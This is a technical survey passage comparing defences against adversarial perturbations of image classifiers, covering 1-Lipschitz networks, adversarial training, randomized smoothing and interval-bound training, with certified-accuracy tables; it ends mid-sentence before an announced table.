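For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst change of ℓ2 size ε lowers the score difference s by ε times the length of the weight vector. With the weights (3, 4) and s = 1 from the earlier example, an ε of 0.1 lowers s to 0.5. Training can counter this by moving the boundary away from the image or by shortening the weight vector, whose length is the Lipschitz constant of s. In this case, adversarial training therefore penalises the Lipschitz constant directly.

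Deep networks have no such formula. The training program runs an attack, usually PGD, on each batch of images and updates the weights using the altered images the attack finds. With ten attack steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. Because the attack may miss the worst change, the trained network has no certificate. The training also doesn't directly target resistance to changes larger than ε.

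TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts by dividing the robust error into two parts: images that the network misclassifies from the start, and images that it classifies correctly but for which some change within ε alters the prediction. Its loss has a term for each:

L(F(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the true class 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked one. The first term is −log 0.9 = 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 6, a common choice, the second term is 1.36, so this image mainly trains the network to keep its probabilities steady. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. TRADES also finds x′ with an attack, so it gives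 no certificate either.

Deel-Lip, the 1-Lipschitz method of Serrurier and colleagues, uses the HKR loss. The first part of this loss rewards a large gap between the average scores of the two classes. It comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The largest gap a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve equals the smallest average distance the images of one class would have to move to become the images of the other.

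If a cat picture and a dog picture are 2 apart, the best 1-Lipschitz score is +1 at the cat and −1 at the dog. Both then have a certified radius of 1, with the boundary halfway between them, and no classifier could give both a larger radius. With thousands of overlapping images, the function with the largest average gap between cat and dog scores may misclassify some of them, and the hinge term is meant to correct those mistakes.

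Deel-Lip is thus the only one of these baselines that comes with certificates, as ABBA networks do. Frank Mamalet, one of its designers, was an examiner of Neacșu's thesis, which makes careless use of that baseline less likely.

### Do ABBA networks outperform these defences?

The strongest claim, that ABBA networks outperform "other state-of-the-art defenses against adversarial white-box attackers", is in the abstract of the thesis chapter. Pesquet repeats it word for word in a talk abstract, *ABBA Neural Networks*. Elsewhere in the thesis summary, Neacșu says only that ABBA networks are competitive with robust signed networks trained by state-of-the-art techniques. *ABBA neural networks*, an entry on the web page of another co-author, Vlad Vasilescu, makes the narrowest claim, that the networks outperform standard adversarial training "at high perturbations". It doesn't mention TRADES or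 Deel-Lip.

No figure in any of these three places supports a claim of superiority at any ε. The thesis summary gives no accuracies under attack for image classifiers and omits their perturbation budgets, Lipschitz targets and attack names. It also gives no certified accuracy for ABBA or Deel-Lip. The printed image results support only the conclusion that ABBA networks match signed networks on clean images. Anyone who wants to test the stronger claims at a particular budget has to start from the journal article.

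For now, "competitive" is the safer description of ABBA networks. The most plausible claim of an advantage is Vasilescu's, which is limited to high perturbations. He would have had no reason to limit it if ABBA networks had also led at small perturbations, so the two accuracy curves probably cross.

There is also good reason to expect a crossing, because a Lipschitz bound limits how fast the scores can change at every distance from the image, while adversarial training targets changes within its training budget. In Qian and Wegman's MNIST test, the Lipschitz-controlled network also did better at a large ℓ2 budget, but the adversarially trained network had been trained on ℓ∞ changes.

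The same problem could affect the ABBA comparison. If an adversarially trained network is tested with a perturbation budget several times larger than the one it was trained with, or under a different norm, its accuracy doesn't show how well adversarial training can work. A fair test at a high ε would need a network trained for that ε. A lead at high perturbations can also be of little use, because both networks may get most images wrong, as they would with accuracies of 20% and 8%.

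Certified accuracy would answer part of the question without depending on the strength of an attack. On MNIST at the usual ℓ2 budget of 1.58, an ABBA network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 certifies an image if its margin exceeds 2.23. The same calculation for Deel-Lip would allow a comparison of the two certified designs. Certified accuracy couldn't show an advantage over adversarial training or TRADES, because a score near zero for those networks would mostly be due to their loose bounds.

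### Limits and later work

Neacșu leaves open whether her training method works for deep networks. The ABBA form also doubles the number of weights and adds computation. If the two halves of a layer's input are u and v, the layer has to compute Au + Bv and Bu + Av. This takes two matrix products rather than four, because the outputs are half the sum and half the difference of (A + B)(u + v) and (A − B)(u − v). An ordinary layer of the same width needs one product, so an ABBA layer can run with about twice the computation. The extra computation hardly matters for the small networks in the tests, but it would on datasets such as ImageNet.

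Her methods mainly address ℓ2 changes, a focus she considers too narrow for real systems. She also leaves for future research networks with recurrent or attention layers, and regression, where controlling the Lipschitz constant may be harder.

Neacșu's web page, last updated in July 2024, lists two related papers from that year. One, written with Vasilescu and Pesquet, is about whether almost non-negative networks are universal approximators. The other is about training graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them, under a tight Lipschitz constraint. Members of the same group wrote both papers, so neither is an independent replication of the image results.

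One of her suggestions, combining Lipschitz control with certified defences such as GloRo Nets, could help with the missing certificates. Projection keeps the Lipschitz bound below its target but does not enlarge the margins, whereas GloRo training penalises every prediction whose margin is too small to certify.

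## What did the tests of 1-Lipschitz networks find?

Early tests on MNIST are now mainly of historical interest. Qian and Wegman's 2018 Lipschitz-controlled network and the 2021 equilibrium networks held up fairly well under large ℓ2 changes, but almost any network has high clean accuracy on MNIST. Researchers have since moved on to CIFAR-10 and harder datasets, and now rarely use MNIST or SVHN.

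Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably. *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) lists a two-million-parameter network using BCOP, an orthogonal convolution from 2019, at 58.2% for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. In 2026, Hu and colleagues reached 81.7% with a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt network trained partly on generated images. Controlled comparisons suggest that the choice of layer explains only a small part of this rise.

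### Scores on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet

LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt have the best recent scores. LiResNet isn't strictly 1-Lipschitz, because it relies on its training loss to keep down an estimate of each block's Lipschitz constant. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) created BRONet by replacing most of LiResNet's blocks with orthogonal BRO layers and changing the loss. LipNeXt, from January 2026, is the latest image classifier in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues.

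The table gives scores without generated training images. Lai and colleagues retrained LiResNet themselves for this comparison.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
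| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 83M | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 133M | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

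The smaller LipNeXt is about the size of BRONet and has higher certified accuracy at every budget. Its lead is about 3 points at each budget on Tiny-ImageNet, but only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, a difference that could be due to chance. BRONet and LiResNet have nearly the same certified accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets.

On Tiny-ImageNet, most failures are images that the network misclassifies even when they are unchanged. At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt fails on 65% of the images, including 54.5% that it misclassifies without any change. On CIFAR-10, it fails on 26.8%, including 15.0% that it misclassifies without any change. Better classification would therefore help much more on Tiny-ImageNet than larger margins alone.

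On CIFAR-10, some older networks still beat LipNeXt at the largest budget, 108/255. AOL certifies 49.0% and SLL 47.1%, compared with 45.9% for the better LipNeXt network, although the clean accuracy of AOL and SLL is 8 to 10 points lower. The SLL scores are uncertain. Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues list 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1% at the three budgets, while *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* lists 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% for a network with the same name, size and clean accuracy. With the higher figures, SLL would beat AOL at every budget.

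### Scores on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, with separate networks for the two budgets.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified, trained for 36/255 | Clean / certified, trained for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83M | Yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
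| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 8 points at ε = 1, but they are comparing the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt with a LiResNet almost 40 times smaller. They list no score at ε = 1 for BRONet or a larger LiResNet, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the design rather than the size.

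At 36/255, LipNeXt's best result is 3.6 points above BRONet trained without generated images, but only 0.5 points above BRONet trained with them. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt is slightly behind the BRONet trained with generated images. Adding two million generated images therefore improved BRONet's result almost as much as switching to LipNeXt's new design with 23 times the parameters. Hu and colleagues didn't train LipNeXt on generated ImageNet images, which might improve its results too.

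LipNeXt makes it practical to train such large networks. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through the training set took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers. LiResNet sometimes produced numbers too large for that format, so Hu and colleagues trained it with 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which take more memory and computation.

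### Seven layers with the same training time

We can't tell from the original papers which layer is best, because the networks they test also differ in many other ways. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the CPL layer, compares it with SOC and Cayley layers in different architectures, on the grounds that the layers are too different to use the same one. CPL resembles SLL but scales its correction by an estimate of the spectral norm.

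In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) put seven layer types into one convolutional architecture. They used the same loss and optimiser for all of them and gave every network the same training time, up to 24 hours on one A100 processor. They tested each layer type in up to four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and used four datasets, including Imagenette, which consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings (12 on Imagenette) of the learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and chose between them using images held back from the training set.

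The table compares each layer's published CIFAR-10 score with its best score across the sizes after 24 hours. All figures are certified accuracies at 36/255. LOT is an orthogonal convolution that needs a matrix square root at every spatial frequency.

| Layer | Published, CIFAR-10 | Equal time, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 61.9% | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
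| CPL | 64.4% | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 64.4% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
| SLL | 65.8% | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | 64.0% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 58.2% | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 59.1% | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

In the equal-time test on CIFAR-10, SLL falls from first in the published ranking to fourth, and SOC rises from fifth to first. SLL's published network had 236 million parameters, more than twice as many as the largest network in that test. SOC's low published score is partly due to its early training method. A later version, trained with a loss term that rewards large margins, had already reached 67.0%.

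SOC scored highest on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny-ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it scores well and uses little time and memory. They suggest SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when fast predictions matter most, since both run as ordinary convolutions after training.

Limiting training time instead of passes through the data penalises slow layers. In two hours, networks of the second-largest size made 522 passes through the CIFAR training set with CPL layers but only 11 with LOT layers. With 24 hours of training, the LOT network of that size scored 58.7%, while the next smaller LOT network scored 64.6%. LOT might rank higher with several weeks of computing time.

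Prach and colleagues attribute much of the ranking to skip connections, which add a layer's input to the result of its main computation. SOC, CPL and SLL have skip connections. AOL and LOT don't, but at the start of training they pass their input on unchanged. BCOP and Cayley have neither feature, and they rank at or near the bottom on CIFAR-10. The pattern is weaker on other datasets, with SLL second to last on Tiny-ImageNet and BCOP second on Imagenette.

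The test also covers only one point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Prach and colleagues fixed the temperature and chose the loss offset to suit 36/255, whereas AOL and SLL are comparatively strong in published results at 108/255. A comparison tuned for that larger budget could rank the methods differently.

The tests excluded Sandwich, another 1-Lipschitz layer, because almost no gradient reached the first layers of the test network. But the published Sandwich network has a certified accuracy of 24.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, so the problem may have been due more to the test network's architecture than to the layer.

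### Layer design

The choice of layer matters less in a better network with more data. Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds of layer in LiResNet, training each version with the same loss and the same generated images. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, certified accuracy ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO, a difference of 1.9 points, compared with 5.2 points in the equal-time test.

Even this small difference isn't due only to the type of layer. Memory limits forced Lai and colleagues to use two LOT layers and six Cayley layers, compared with twelve BRO layers. The Cayley version still reached 77.7%, although Cayley had the lowest CIFAR-10 score in the equal-time test. BRO led SOC by 0.1 points and LiResNet's own layers by 0.2, which is too little to rank them.

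LipNeXt tested its network's components and found one to be essential, the shift that moves values between neighbouring positions. Without it, the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, because each position could no longer use information from the others until the final pooling. Shifting every channel instead of a quarter of them lowered certified accuracy to 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that this loses information about where features were in the picture.

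Other choices made little difference. LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Replacing it with the more common sorting of pairs lowered the score by 0.5 points. Leaving out the regular step that makes the matrices exactly orthogonal again lowered it by 0.9 points.

### The training loss

Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network can't give every training image a large margin, so training should stop spending effort on images that already have one. Their logit annealing loss is

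−T · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y,

where p_y is the probability of the true class after the loss subtracts an offset ξ from that class's score and divides all the scores by the temperature T. They use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − p_y)^β shrinks as the margin grows. With a single rival class, it is about 0.71 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They derive a lower limit on the average margin loss, which lies between 0 and 1, by showing that a small Lipschitz constant limits a network's complexity. But their limit on complexity grows with the ℓ2 norm of the images. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a norm well above 10, which makes the lower limit on the loss negative for margins of the size they observed. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out large margins on every image. In their experiments,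 no training image had a margin above 2, even with a loss that rewarded larger margins more strongly.

In a small convolutional network, replacing cross-entropy with the new loss raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by 1.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Compared with a stronger baseline, the loss that LiResNet uses, the new loss raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.4 points at 36/255 and lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255.

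On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Step | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 98M parameters | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| New loss | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
| Different pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| BRO layers | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
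| Two million generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |

At 36/255, the generated images added 3.1 points, the loss added 1.3, and the pooling and the BRO layers added 0.5 each. These gains might differ if the changes were made in a different order. LipNeXt uses the older LiResNet loss, so the new loss can't explain its lead over BRONet, and adding the new loss to LipNeXt might improve it further.

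### Model size

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) describes robust classification as needing larger networks and more data than ordinary classification. Size alone isn't enough, since an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certifies 23.2% on Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, while LipNeXt certifies 32.0% with 64 million.

Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger raised its certified accuracy at every budget on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered it at the two larger budgets. Hu and colleagues report that scaling further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

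That decline, which they attribute to robust overfitting, disappeared when they added generated images. Doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters then improved every score on both CIFAR datasets. At 36/255, certified accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.2% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, LipNeXt kept improving as it grew, without generated data. On 400 of the classes at ε = 1, the certified accuracy of 32-layer networks rose from 22.9% at a width of 1,024 channels to 30.0% at 4,096. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the widest network had 16 times as many, and each doubling of the parameters added about 1.8 points on average. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the parameters from one to two billion added 1.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.9 at ε = 36/255.

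Width helped more than depth. A network with 32 layers of width 2,048 certified 26.2%. Doubling the width quadrupled the parameters and added 3.8 points. Quadrupling the number of layers instead also quadrupled the parameters. Hu and colleagues print two different scores for that deeper network, 26.8% and 28.9%, so the gain from depth was either 0.6 or 2.7 points.

### Generated training images

Adding generated images to the training data had the largest effect of any single change on CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues added four million images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images. Each training batch contained three generated images for every real one. They used one million generated images for CIFAR-100 and two million for ImageNet.

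| BRONet, gain in percentage points | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Both CIFAR tests also dropped weight decay, which may account for a small part of those gains. LiResNet and LipNeXt improved by similar amounts on CIFAR-10, so the benefit probably does not depend on BRO layers.

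The gains are modest for the amount of data. Adding four million generated pictures makes the CIFAR-10 training set about 81 times larger, which is a little over six doublings. Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about five points for each doubling of real images, so at that rate one or two doublings would give the same 7.7 points. The rate must fall as accuracy rises, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a generated picture improves accuracy much less than a real one. The smaller gain on ImageNet is less surprising, since two million pictures make that training set only about 2.6 times larger.

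### Accuracy under attack

Lai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack against a 37-million-parameter BRONet. Each cell gives certified accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.9% / 76.1% | 55.3% / 69.7% | 40.4% / 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0% / 47.3% | 28.7% / 41.0% | 19.4% / 35.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 29.2% / 36.3% | 19.7% / 31.7% | 12.3% / 27.5% |

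The gap on CIFAR-10 grows from 6 percentage points at the smallest perturbation budget to 22 at the largest. BRONet's layers preserve length, but its certificate still assumes that every layer passes on the most damaging change at full strength and in the worst direction, which rarely happens with real images. Part of the gap may also come from errors that AutoAttack failed to find.

Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for LipNeXt, nor do Prach and colleagues for their seven layers. Their rankings therefore compare only certified accuracy, and the order of true robustness could be different. On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, the smaller LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 45.9%, which lies within the range of 40.4% to 62.6% for this BRONet. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is higher, but BRONet may withstand at least as many attacks.

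A fault in the certificate is also harder to notice when a network isn't tested with attacks. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iterative calculation could produce matrices that weren't orthogonal when training started from a common type of random weights. Prach and colleagues left out ECO, another orthogonal convolution, because its published code gave layers with Lipschitz constants above 1 in their architecture.

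They caught the problem with a simple test that needs no attack. A 1-Lipschitz layer can't move any two inputs further apart, so the spread of a batch of images around their average shouldn't increase from one layer to the next. It did increase in the ECO network. They also estimated the spectral norm of every linear layer after training, though these estimates can be slightly too low. It would be sensible to run both checks, along with AutoAttack, on the saved LipNeXt networks.

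## How do these networks compare with other defences?

Two robustness figures are comparable only if they use the same dataset, norm, perturbation budget and kind of evidence (an attack or a proof). Papers also need to state each network's size, its training data and the compute used per prediction, because a larger network or extra images can raise the figure by many points even if the method is no better.

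On CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues scores 73.2% and a network that De Palma trained on adversarial examples scores 73.26%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. LipNeXt's figure is certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, which is a lower limit on its robust accuracy at that budget. De Palma's figure is an upper limit, because it is accuracy under AutoAttack, measured at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

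De Palma also tried to prove the adversarially trained network robust on the first 500 test images, and succeeded for six of them (1.2%). The network may still be robust on most of the others, because verifiers rarely finish in a reasonable time on networks trained this way. The attack it faced was also harder in one respect than the changes LipNeXt's certificates cover, because an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 0.43, about three times LipNeXt's limit of 36/255.

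The mismatch grows with larger ℓ∞ budgets. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length up to 12 times 36/255. That result and LipNeXt's 73.2% don't show that the two defences are equally robust, because the first is accuracy measured under attack in the ℓ∞ norm and the second is proven accuracy in the ℓ2 norm.

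Brau and colleagues sort defences by whether they make a network more robust and whether that robustness can be proved. The table also shows how much computation each defence needs per image after training.

| Defence | Evidence | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Accuracy under the attacks tried so far | One forward pass, with no certificate |
| Interval-bound training | Proof | Up to 600 seconds of search in De Palma's tests |
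| Randomized smoothing | Proof with a small, stated chance of error | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Proof | One forward pass |

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. It then predicts the class that f returns most often.

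Let p_A be the probability that f returns this class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The prediction of g can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. Most programs replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The simpler formula can waste a lot when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. If p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.1, it gives 0.13 and the full formula gives 0.38.

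The simpler formula is another form of the two-class Lipschitz certificate, |f(x)|/L. Averaging over the noise ensures that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, however steep f is. Smoothing therefore provides this bound for any network, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network gets its bound from its layers.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from n noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound in the formula. With n = 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of error, the bound is 0.99993 even if every copy gets the same class, so the radius can't exceed 3.81σ. This limit drops to 3.20σ with 10,000 copies and 2.46σ with 1,000. A tester who uses σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies therefore can't certify any image at a radius of 1.

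The chance of error applies to each image. In a test of 10,000 images, an average of up to ten lower bounds will be too high, although an overestimated p_A doesn't always lead to a false certificate.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard smoothing with 100,000 copies of each image took 9.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet, using an A100 processor. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer without a powerful graphics processor, even a compact CIFAR-10 network took 691 seconds per image. One A100 would need 71 days to certify the whole ImageNet validation set, so testers often certify only a few hundred images. With 500 images, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about four points.

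In 2024, Voracek published more efficient confidence bounds that can reduce certification time. With these bounds, certification took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 34.2%, compared with 34.6% for the standard method.

Smoothing also needs a network that can classify noisy images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a smoothed network trained without noise classified 8.4% of images correctly at a radius of 0, which is worse than guessing. Training with noise raised this to 63.4%. The theorem holds for any classifier, but an ordinary one usually needs retraining, or a denoiser in front of it, before the theorem certifies much.

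### Smoothing and 1-Lipschitz networks at equal budgets

On ImageNet, both families have results at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The LipNeXt score in the table is from Hu and colleagues, and the standard smoothing score is from Lin and colleagues. The other scores are from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which quotes them from the leaderboard of a survey by Li and colleagues.

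| Method | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | 22.4% | One forward pass |
| Standard smoothing | 34.6% | 2 minutes |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 45.0% | Not given |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model as denoiser | 54.3% | 26 minutes |
| DensePure, also with a diffusion model | 67.0% | 36 minutes |

Smoothing leads by 12 to 45 points, and it also leads at the smaller budget of 36/255 (0.141). Standard smoothing certifies 52.7% of images at a radius of 0.25, and certified accuracy can't be lower at a smaller radius, so it certifies at least 52.7% at 36/255. LipNeXt's best score there is 41.2%.

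One likely reason is that smoothing places no restriction on the network. A tester can smooth a transformer, even though standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The methods that use diffusion models also benefit from a second large network and the images it was trained on. LipNeXt's certificates have no chance of error and take thousands of times less computation. These advantages matter most for a system that has to certify each picture as it arrives.

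The results are closer on CIFAR-10, where the budgets don't quite match. Smoothing papers report results at 0.25 and 0.5, while Hu and colleagues use 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. The largest LipNeXt network, trained with generated images, reaches certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at those three budgets. Its certified accuracy must therefore lie between 68.6% and 81.7% at 0.25, and can't exceed 55.8% at 0.5.

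Emmanouilidis and colleagues list SmoothAdv, a smoothed classifier with adversarial training, at 81.0% for a radius of 0.25 and 54.4% for 0.5. An ensemble of smoothed networks reaches 67.0% and 60.2%. The ensemble scores at least 4.4 points higher than LipNeXt at 0.5 but lower at 0.25. SmoothAdv probably scores higher than LipNeXt at 0.25, where linear interpolation between LipNeXt's scores gives about 72%. Standard smoothing with σ = 0.5 reaches 51.8% at 0.25, well below both SmoothAdv and LipNeXt, although less noise would suit such a small radius better.

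A small σ favours clean accuracy and a large σ favours accuracy at large radii, so if a paper picks the best σ for each budget, the scores in one row come from several classifiers. Scores for the same defence can also differ between papers. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, an ensemble method by Horváth and colleagues scores 44.6% in Emmanouilidis and colleagues' table but 39.6% in Lin and colleagues' table, which uses σ = 0.5 throughout.

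### Certified scores without a proof

Some recent scores labelled "certified" come from estimates and shouldn't be compared with proven ones. For example, Lin and colleagues report 75.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1 for their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which takes 0.7 seconds per image. LipNeXt scores far lower, 55.8%, even at a radius of less than 0.5.

The method replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around the image and calculates how noise would spread the scores. It then approximates that spread with a simpler probability distribution and samples from that. The confidence bound accounts for random sampling error, but not for the difference between the approximation and the real network, which can be very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method gives 85.4% at a radius of 0, while sampling the real network gives 8.4%.

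Lin and colleagues describe their certificates as formal guarantees, and they prove that the simpler distribution is close to the one it replaces when noise changes the scores only slightly. But the proof takes the linear approximation as given and contains a constant that they don't calculate. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28, and a linear approximation can't be trusted over that distance.

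Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 45.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1. They fit a bell-shaped cluster to each class in the output of a pretrained image encoder and derive a safe radius from the margin between clusters. Converting this radius back to pixels requires a Lipschitz bound for the encoder near each image. They estimate the bound with CLEVER, which samples gradients around the image and extrapolates to the steepest slope. If the samples miss a steeper place, the estimate can be too low and the radius too large. Their theorem holds for the true constant, so using a proved bound instead would give real certificates, but the scores would probably be much lower.

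### Certified training for the ℓ∞ norm

For ℓ∞ changes, most researchers train ordinary ReLU networks with interval bounds. If the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, each value lies in an interval of half-width ε. A linear layer Wx + b turns intervals with midpoints c and half-widths r into ones with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

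Interval bounds are quick to compute but loose, because they don't account for how units depend on one another. For example, if two units both equal the same pixel value, and that value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Fully non-negative networks avoid this problem for individual scores. Their scores never decrease as pixels get brighter, so every score is lowest when all pixels are ε darker and highest when all are ε brighter. Two forward passes therefore give the exact range of each score. The certificate can still miss some robust predictions, because it compares the predicted class's lowest score with a rival's highest, and these can't occur in the same picture. Even so, it would be a quick ℓ∞ test for the fully non-negative networks in Neacșu's experiments.

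The simplest training method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes the loss from the worst scores that the intervals allow. Tighter bounds exist, but De Palma notes that the loosest ones have trained better networks because they give a smoother loss. IBP's drawback is low clean accuracy. To address this, a newer method, CC-IBP, combines two margins, giving weight α to the lower bound on the margin and 1 − α to the margin on an adversarial example. The loss of De Palma, Bunel and colleagues uses the same weighting but combines losses instead of margins.

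On CIFAR-10, De Palma uses α = 0.01 for a budget of 2/255 and α = 0.5 for 8/255. A small α leaves the interval bounds too loose to prove much by themselves, so a stronger verifier checks the network after training. It splits the problem into cases in which particular ReLU units are on or off, and continues until it settles every case or runs out of time.

De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, adds an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The student network learns to produce values similar to the teacher's just before the last layer, while the CC-IBP loss keeps it easy to verify. At 2/255, the teacher scored 73.3% under AutoAttack and the student 70.7%, but the student's certified accuracy on the first 500 images was 64.4%, compared with the teacher's 1.2%.

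The next table gives CIFAR-10 results from De Palma's comparison. Each pair is clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

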